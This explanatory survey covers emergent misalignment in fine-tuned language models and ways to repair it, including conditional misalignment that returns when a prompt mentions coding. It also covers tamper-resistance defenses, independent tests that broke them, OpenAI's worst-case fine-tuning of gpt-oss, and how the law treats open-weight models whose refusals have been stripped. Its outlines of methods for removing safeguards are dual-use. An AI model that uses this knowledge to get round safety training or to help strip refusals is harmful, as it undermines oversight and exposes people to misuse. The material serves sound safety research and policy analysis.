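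Early stopping can also leave conditional misalignment behind. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a saved copy as safe if it did not score significantly worse on their neutral sentences. On prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early copy of the large Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned one.

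### Blocking the features during training

Another approach is to stop a model from strengthening the harmful features in the first place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a method like Wang and colleagues' to find 20 features that controlled misalignment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice while penalizing any harmful change in those features:

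total error = task error + λ × Σ max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

Here *z* is a feature's strength in the model during training, *z*₀ is its strength in an unchanged copy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a feature's strength is 2 in the copy and training raises it to 5, the penalty before weighting is 9. If training lowers it to 1, there is no penalty. A matching term covers the features that weaken as misalignment grows.

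With no penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40 percent of the test questions. A penalty weight (λ) of 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent, and a λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalized layer avoided most of that incoherence and still cut misalignment from 38 to 3 percent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained the model on bad advice in other subjects, which suggests that different kinds of bad data cause misalignment through some of the same internal mechanisms.

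These results came from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under heavy penalties. With a λ of 3,000, about 32 percent of answers were misaligned after two passes. That penalty is much weaker than the one that gave 2.8 percent, so comparing the two figures overstates the effect of the extra training.

The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had remained quiet and the model must have reached the same behavior some other way. To find the cause, the researchers ran the original model alongside the misaligned one and, for every new token, copied the original's internal state at the penalized layer (layer 20 of 32) into the misaligned model. This eliminated the misaligned answers, so the cause had to be in that layer or an earlier one. A new search of the layer found other features with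 about 60 percent as much influence over misalignment as the original set. Blocking those as well kept misalignment lower during long training.

Wei and colleagues' attempt to protect refusals by freezing weights failed in much the same way. *BLOCK-EM* put more pressure on the model than the repair experiments did, because every additional step trained it on more bad advice. It shows how a block on known features can fail under continued bad training, but it does not show that a repaired model would drift back on its own.

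### What repair removed, and the place of capability

Training a model on insecure code teaches it to write insecure code and to misbehave more broadly, and retraining does not reduce both equally. Wang and colleagues compared their two retrained models, one retrained on secure code and the other on health advice. Both had almost stopped giving misaligned answers to general questions, but the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code, apparently because health advice left more of the coding habit in place.

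Dubiński and colleagues draw a related distinction between a general shift in a model's behavior and behavior that depends on context. In GPT-4o, mixing good data into the training data removed nearly all of the general shift but left much of the conditional behavior. Training on ten thousand good conversations at the end removed nearly all of both. The conditional behavior was still broad, since a reminder of coding could bring out harmful advice or extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code.

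There is less evidence on capability, but it mostly suggests that broad misconduct can be removed without losing much capability. With λ at 1,000, which roughly halved misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model gave incorrect financial advice about as reliably as the model trained without a penalty. Across six subjects, a stronger setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent and performance on the trained task by an average of about 4 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein's early copies also kept most of their skill at writing insecure code. But these are narrow, undesirable skills, and keeping them does not show that a model's general abilities are intact.

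Dubiński and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as a broader check. Their repaired GPT-4o model and the one trained on 20 percent poisonous recipes both scored about as well as the original, whereas a fully misaligned model had scored only 47.4 percent. But a model that has learned to lie will do badly on this test even if it can still answer correctly. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether the misconduct was visible than of what the model could do.

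The link between size and misalignment could also be a link between capability and misalignment, since larger models usually know more and can do more. They may represent malicious characters more fully, or generalize more easily from a few bad examples. But these experiments only compared finished models, and nobody reduced a model's capability to check whether it became harder to misalign.

One study suggests that planted backdoors can share machinery with a model's ordinary abilities. Lasnier and others (2026), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, studied backdoors that make a model switch languages and found that the attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle the output language. Removing those heads might therefore damage an ordinary ability along with the backdoor. Retraining may avoid that damage, because it can change how a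 model responds to a trigger and leave the rest of the mechanism in use.

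## Training a model so that removing its safeguards breaks it

In most released models, refusal and capability aren't linked, so a small amount of inexpensive fine-tuning can remove refusal and leave capability intact. Several groups have tried to link them by training a model so that harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress or damages the model's general ability. These defenses did well in their developers' own tests, but several failed in independent tests. One model whose defense mostly held could barely carry on a conversation.

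### Making a harmful task expensive to learn

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, argued that developers should expect a model's weights to reach people with bad intentions sooner or later, as Meta's first Llama model did when it leaked online. They proposed a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but gives no head start on a chosen harmful one. Their measure of the head start compares the released weights θ with random weights θᵣ:

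head start = max *M*(*f*(θ, *D*)) − max *M*(*f*(θᵣ, *D*))

Here *D* is a small dataset for the harmful task, *f* is a way of fine-tuning on it, and *M* scores the result. Each maximum is over many ways of fine-tuning, since a determined person would try several and keep the best. If the head start is zero or less, that person would do at least as well starting from an untrained network.

Henderson and colleagues trained a model for how it would behave after someone had fine-tuned it, whereas ordinary safety training improves the model as released. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that fine-tuned copies do badly at that task while the original still does well at the desired one. The technique comes from meta-learning, which is normally used to find weights from which a model can learn new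 tasks quickly.

They tested this on a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The model had to keep its ability to identify a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender, which the researchers had made harder to guess by replacing the pronouns with "they". After fine-tuning, the protected model was no better at identifying gender than a network trained from random weights. A similar method without the inner loop had no visible effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to make the model resist up to 1,000 actual steps.

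The test involved one narrow task that the developer defined in advance, and the model did not need the blocked skill for anything else. A chat model is a harder case because its developer wants it to keep most of the knowledge needed to answer a harmful request.

### The nested objective

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* applied the two loops to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The inner loop starts from the current weights, θ₀ = θ, and takes *K* steps of harmful fine-tuning:

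θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇*L*ₕₐᵣₘ(θₖ)

*L*ₕₐᵣₘ is the model's error on the harmful training text, ∇ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. After *K* steps, the weights are θ_K. The outer loop then looks for the starting weights θ that minimize

λ₁ × average of *L*_resist(θ_K) + λ₂ × *L*_keep(θ)

The first term, averaged over several kinds of simulated attack, is large when the fine-tuned copy has become dangerous. The second is large when the original model has lost ordinary ability. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to set how much each term counts.

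Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects θ_K would mean tracing it through all 64 simulated steps of the attack. The researchers avoided this by treating the attack's total effect as a fixed shift δ, so that θ_K = θ + δ. They calculated how the weights should change at θ + δ and applied that change to θ.

The choice of *L*_resist made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded high error on harmful text, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell, so later steps went ahead as usual. Rewarding high entropy worked better. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* summed over all possible next tokens, is highest when the model gives them all the same probability. In one long test, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, three times as many as the training had simulated.

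The main experiments used this method to suppress hazardous knowledge, which the researchers measured with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The table shows average accuracy after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long.

| Percent correct | Hazard test, no safeguard | Hazard test, with safeguard | Hazard test, after attacks | Other subjects, without → with safeguard |
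|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Guessing scores 25 percent. In biology, the result was a large improvement over four other methods, which let accuracy recover to between 61 and 66 percent. Accuracy in other subjects fell by an average of 10.6 points. That figure leaves out the subjects closest to each hazard, where the loss may well be greater. In biology, a weaker setting of λ₁ preserved 7.8 more points of general accuracy but let the hazard score reach 39.9 percent after the attacks.

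The method was much less effective at protecting refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, trick prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the protected model and 72.5 percent against the ordinary one. The protected model's conversation score had already fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

Instead of simulating attacks, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the information about harmful text from a model's internal states. Their method minimizes

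*L*_keep + α × *L*_noise − β × *L*ₕₐᵣₘ

*L*_noise measures how far the model's internal states on harmful text are from random noise. The last term has a minus sign, so training rewards the model for predicting harmful text badly.

One experiment fine-tuned ordinary and protected versions of the small Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. A classifier then scored their answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The ordinary model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, while the protected model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Additional safety training of the usual kind gave no protection. The protected model lost no more than two points on any of seven standard tests and could still learn harmless writing tasks as well as the ordinary model.

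Rosati and colleagues attribute the protection to how many of the network's layers the training changes. Freezing the first ten layers during the defensive training left the model with no protection, while freezing the last dozen made little difference. A simpler defense that only raised the error on harmful text changed mainly the last layers and failed against stronger attacks. A readout of the protected model's internal states also detected harmful text less accurately, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore the lost accuracy. This suggests the method removed some of the model's internal representation of harm.

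The protection was narrow, however. It covered types of harm that the researchers had held back from training, as long as the examples came from the same collection. Harmful questions from another collection could break it, and so could stronger fine-tuning.

### Setting harmful and ordinary learning against each other

The two methods above try to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, let it go ahead but make it damage the model. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the error on harmful text and *g*ₒ the gradient on ordinary text. A small step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by −η*g*ₕ, which changes the ordinary error by about

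−η *g*ₕ · *g*ₒ = −η × |*g*ₕ| × |*g*ₒ| × cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ₒ)

Wang and colleagues train the model to make the cosine between the two gradients negative, so that they point in opposing directions. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is −0.5, a step that lowers the harmful error by 0.01 raises the ordinary error by 0.005. A second term makes the model initially worse at predicting harmful text, so an attacker must take more of these damaging steps. A third term trains the model on refusals, which also keeps its ordinary performance stable.

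The aim is to train a real model that behaves like the invented model B, whose exam score collapsed along with its refusals. The table shows a test on Llama 2 in which the harmful fine-tuning used categories of harm absent from the defensive training. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Harmful fine-tuning | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: general ability | Protected model: harmfulness | Protected model: general ability |
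|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Gentlest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Stronger | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Stronger still | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became very harmful but kept almost all of its general ability, while the protected model lost nearly half of its general ability under the strongest attack. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks no longer caused this collapse, so the term evidently creates the link between safety and capability.

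The result of the gentlest attack weakens the claim that the defense carries over to new kinds of harm. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 percent and general ability stays above 30. The gentlest attack met that standard, although it left the protected model much less harmful than the ordinary one. The tests also included no models with more than 8 billion parameters.

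### Independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the developers' tests of representation noising and tamper-resistant training. For representation noising, they used the same model, data and code, but randomly shuffled the fine-tuning examples. In two of the settings, the worst of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Tamper-resistant training also failed in some runs when they changed only the random seed.

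One good result is weak evidence that a defense is secure, because an attacker can try again and keep the best model. If a defense withstands 80 percent of independent attacks, the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

An early version of the work on tamper-resistant training claimed that the safeguard resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. After the retest, the researchers found that software had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks had shuffled the data only in orders already used to train the defense. After they fixed this, the safeguard held fairly consistently for 500 steps, but the results varied from run to run at 1,000.

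*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of removing hazardous biology knowledge from the same Llama 3 model. It tested them with fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps and with other kinds of tampering. The table gives four of the results, including the one for circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering.

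| Safeguard | Hazard test before tampering (percent) | Hazard test after worst tampering (percent) | MMLU (percent) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 28 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

All the methods that left the model usable lost most of their effect within 16 steps of fine-tuning. For six of the eight, a single step raised the hazard score by more than 25 points. Tamper-resistant training mostly kept its effect, but the model often didn't write fluently, which is why Che and colleagues call its resistance "unremarkable". The model was the best of nine versions they tested, including the developers' own release, so poor settings probably don't explain the damage.

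The result also suggests that the developers' figure of a 10.6-point loss understates the damage, because they measured it only with multiple-choice questions. A model this badly damaged is weak evidence that safety and capability can be tied together, because it had lost its abilities before anyone attacked it.

Testing a defense only against fine-tuning is not enough. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simpler changes can still defeat defenses that resist fine-tuning.

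### Whether a lasting coupling is possible

Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore. But someone who has downloaded a model can copy it before changing anything, so if an attempt to remove the safeguards makes it collapse, they can go back to the original file and try again.

The coupling that Wang and colleagues create is also limited because it depends on the directions of two gradients, which shift as the weights change. Unless those gradients are exactly opposed, some direction improves harmful and ordinary performance together. The defense makes the usual harmful fine-tuning damage ordinary performance, but it does not give the model a shared mechanism in which ordinary ability depends on refusal. Wang and colleagues say future work should examine attacks designed to preserve capability.

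Defenses that slow harmful learning have a related weakness. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows that rewriting a network without changing its answers can change how fast it learns. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that defenses that control the speed of learning have fundamental limits, and suggests looking to cryptography and changes in model architecture instead. Neither alternative yet has results comparable to those above.

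Even a perfect defense could not make misusing a model cost more than switching to another one. The tamper-resistance researchers assume that an attacker will not spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because anyone able to do so could train an unprotected model. Another open model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards sets a much lower limit. In practice, the most a defense can add to an attacker's costs is the difference in cost between using the protected model unaltered and using the cheapest substitute.

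### What the extra cost is worth

Qi and colleagues compare these defenses to safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can plan around that figure, and Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make similarly limited claims about their defenses. The comparison understates one risk, because a burglar has to break into each safe separately, while the first person to remove a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

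Making safeguards harder to remove therefore helps most against people who work alone and cannot find a copy of the model with the safeguards already removed. It may also matter in court. The tamper-resistance researchers argue that American law requires AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that developers could be liable if their safeguards are easy to remove.

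A defense that cannot stop a determined attacker may still help users who want to keep the safeguards, because accidental loss is easier to prevent than deliberate removal. In one test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary and protected models on sensitive but harmless questions. The ordinary model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 100 to 90 percent, while the protected model's fell from 100 to 98 percent.

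### The burden on legitimate users

The objection that these defenses also burden legitimate users is strongest against tamper-resistant training, because the loss of general ability affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues got longer-lasting protection by filtering the pretraining data, with almost no loss of general ability.

People who do fine-tune the model face a further risk. The tamper-resistance researchers report that when their safeguard withstands an attack, the model's ordinary abilities are low afterwards. They consider this the attacker's problem, but accept that it could also happen to a legitimate user whose data include some restricted material. Training on economics did not cause this problem, and it raised the accuracy of the model with the biology safeguard in that subject from 59.7 to 64.7 percent. A vaccine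 laboratory would have more difficulty, because the text it needs may closely resemble the text the safeguard is meant to block.

The burden looks lighter in the self-destructive model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary data mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20 percent of the total, its general ability did not change, so the harmful examples did not trigger the collapse, at least at the one training strength they tried. Its harmfulness reached 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent in the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, it also wrongly refused fewer safe requests than the ordinary model, 16 percent compared with 24 percent.

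In all these methods, the developer decides what counts as harmful and collects examples of it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this choice involves value judgments and can build in bias. Users can read and dispute the restrictions in a licence, but a restriction in the weights is harder to see, and a legitimate user may discover it only when fine-tuning fails.

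## What this means for releasing model weights

A company can replace a faulty model that runs on its own servers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with open releases. A developer that has published its weights can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working.

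Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk remaining after release depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, since users can switch off any filters outside the model. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models.

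Releasing a model's weights makes them available to people with very different resources at the same time. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models without changing them, from skilled developers, professional teams and organizations with nearly the resources of the original developer. Any of them can share an altered model with the rest, so whether anyone removes the safeguard matters more than how many people could.

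### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often judged the risk of a release by how often the model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. These OpenAI researchers did their study before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a finished model but not build one of that quality from scratch.

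The researchers then tried what such an attacker might do. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without lowering its general ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on hacking puzzles like those in competitions. They published only an outline of the method and did not release the altered models.

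They compared the results with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open model in biology, though often by a small margin. Refusals had hidden some of this ability in the released model, which scored zero on a test of long written answers because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline on the same test.

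The extra training had almost no effect in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the gains from training on the hardest puzzles were within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. They failed mostly because they managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, not because they lacked specialized knowledge.

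Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Their reasoning holds even if further fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, provided that the altered model still falls short of a dangerous level of capability and adds little to what people could already download.

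Both comparisons are rough. The researchers did not give the other open models the same training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may have understated the worst case, because their training data were limited and their tools were simple. Their estimate also reflects the methods of August 2025, and people can keep retraining the released weights with better ones. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology, so its best systems had reached the threshold.

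OpenAI's filtering of its pretraining data was a safeguard that might have outlasted the attack, but it had no visible effect. OpenAI had filtered the data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size, but gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced like this. A model can still learn a great deal from half a dataset, and the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* had a large effect. Casper and colleagues add that developers often do not publish how much they filtered, which makes such comparisons difficult.

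### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for releasing gpt-oss depended on what other models could do at the time, so the comparison has to be repeated as those models improve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of capability.

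Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open model on December 3, when it was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases do not show a steady trend. At release, the largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

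Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

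| Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch's combined index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Scores on public and private benchmarks may differ because developers can train toward questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models may be further behind the best private ones.

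If someone can remove an open model's refusals in a few hours, the safeguards on closed models can keep a given level of ability from people who want it without refusals for roughly as long as open models take to reach that level. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Developers of open models can keep a hazardous skill out of reach for longer by leaving it out of training, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

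Hacking skills have changed most since the gpt-oss study. AISI found in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February on short tasks, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar result. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a leading closed model until about step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, which used different simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. AISI also reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models, which suggests that those models had little safety in this area to remove.

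Z.ai trained its next GLM model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws, and it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. OpenAI could release gpt-oss with little concern about hacking because even an altered version was poor at it, but a developer can no longer assume that an altered model will be poor at hacking.

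### Models with their safeguards removed

In July 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This figure measures how many such models are available, not how much people use them. It may include several copies of one altered model, and it leaves out models that lost their refusals by accident or whose uploaders did not tag the change.

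Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or produce malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available in November, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had treated them differently. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so someone had altered it and published the altered version within about seven weeks.

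People disagree about how much harm this sharing does. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the altered models to everyone goes much further. Makers of the removal tools reply that users may have legitimate reasons to want a model that answers everything. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction helped make such editing possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

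Some harm from altered models is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Selection among derived models

Users of open models can choose among many derived versions, and developers can build new versions on popular ones. If both groups favor capable, compliant models, refusals should become rarer with each round of new versions, while a safety trait should persist if removing it reduces capability. This is a theoretical argument about selection, not a finding about real models.

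Suppose that in each round an unrestricted version gains a fraction *b* more users than a refusing one because it complies, and loses a fraction *c* of them because it is less capable. Each round then multiplies the ratio of unrestricted to refusing models in use by

(1 + *b*)(1 − *c*)

If *b* is 10 percent and removing the restrictions doesn't reduce capability, unrestricted models that start as 1 percent of the total make up more than half of it after 50 rounds. The two effects cancel out when *c* is about 9 percent. If *c* is higher, the unrestricted models gradually disappear.

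Halloran's average losses are about 13 percent for harmful fine-tuning, which is above that line, and 2 percent for weight editing, which is below it. If users left in proportion to the lost ability, the fine-tuned versions would fall out of use and the edited ones would spread. The least damaging removal method would then become the most common, so an average over all methods would make refusals look safer than they are.

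If removing a model's safeguards makes it less capable, every copy of the modified model is less capable too. Restoring filtered knowledge, by contrast, takes effort only once, because everyone else can copy the result. Filtering therefore protects a population of models only until someone who is able to restore the knowledge does so and publishes the weights.

Refusals could also become rarer even if nobody prefers models without them, because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens them. If each round of fine-tuning removed refusals from 5 percent of the models that still had them, about 60 percent of the original models would still refuse after ten rounds.

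There are reasons to doubt that this happens on a large scale. A hospital or a bank may prefer a model that refuses, which would make *b* negative for those users. Many developers probably start from the original release each time rather than from someone else's version, so changes would not build up. The original also remains available, however many altered versions people make. And the argument is about what most models are like, but someone who wants help with a crime needs only one suitable model.

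The available evidence is consistent with parts of the argument but doesn't test it. One uploader in Stokel-Walker's article advertises that an altered model refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, which suggests that some users choose models for their compliance. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that derived models are often uploaded without the original model's usage restrictions. Dropping a written restriction is easy and doesn't make the model less capable, so if the argument is right, we should expect such restrictions to be lost.

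A proper test would measure refusals and capabilities in models derived from the same original and track which models gained users. Researchers would need to know how the models are related. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which original a model came from, and a proposed searchable map of public models. If the argument is right, refusals should be less common in models further removed from the original release, and the most capable unrestricted versions should gain the most users.

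### Whether to publish the weights

Supporters of open release point to benefits that do not depend on whether refusals survive fine-tuning. People can run open models privately and adapt them to local needs. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. Open weights also make safety research possible for outside researchers, who could not have done most of the experiments on internal directions, weight editing and tampering without them.

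Many supporters also argue that a developer should be responsible only for the risk that a release adds. If an open model offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal. They would require the most testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and much less for models well below them.

The result depends on which model the developer uses for comparison. A closed model of equal ability is a fair comparison only if it is as easy to misuse. In their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model with trick prompts. If attackers would get less than that from the closed model because of its safeguards, an open model adds more risk than the comparison suggests.

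Judging each release only by the risk it adds also lets small increases accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and each new release adds 3 points. After ten releases the score is 70, though no single release added much. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues themselves recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

The main argument for withholding some weights is that release is permanent, while a developer that waits can still release them later. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, and setting the limits lower than for a closed model. Their framework would allow full release at low risk, restricted or staged release at moderate risk, and no release above certain limits. They also consider how well a society can defend itself, so the same model could be acceptable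 at one time and not at another.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under a permissive licence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. Two weeks is enough to find and fix some flaws, but a staged release doesn't make the model's refusals any harder to remove once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of good practice, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework.

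Others think that restricting models is hopeless. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a very capable hacking model at home, and focus on improving computer security. Better defenses would help whether or not refusals last. But developers can often patch software faster than a society can prepare for a biological threat, so the argument is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. It is also not a reason to give defenders less time to prepare.

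Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems whose solutions would make the choice less stark. They call for better ways to filter training data, build models that resist tampering and test models after tampering, and for ways to release models in stages and trace the models later built from them. One open problem is whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

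### Responsibility for modified models

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who is responsible for a modified model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

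Under EU law, publishing a model's weights exempts its provider from some duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them with adversarial methods, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

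The rules are much lighter for people who modify a model. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines offer a rule of thumb that the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider then must document only the modification, although the law firm Slaughter and May notes that heavier duties apply if the original model posed systemic risk.

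The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's safety changes. For a model in *Deep Ignorance*, a threshold of one third of the original training computation would be about 150 times what the longest attack used, and removing refusals usually takes far less than that attack. Someone could remove every refusal from a model and stay well below the threshold, while a company that trained it heavily in a new language might cross it.

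The threshold is only an indication, so a regulator might still decide that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. The European Commission says the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Companies have complained that the distinctions are hard to apply, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader outside Europe.

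Other governments have gone less far. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Tse and colleagues report that a national standards committee in China has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and specify prohibited uses. They consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes. Since the developer no longer controls access, they see the websites that host models as one of the main places left to apply controls.

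The EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent since December 2, 2026. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the ban also covers providers of general-purpose models who fail to put "reasonable safeguards" in place. The firm recommends filtering the training data and adding classifiers that check requests and outputs. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the classifiers, which leaves only the data filtering and the model's safety training. Regulators and courts may have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove in an afternoon is reasonable.
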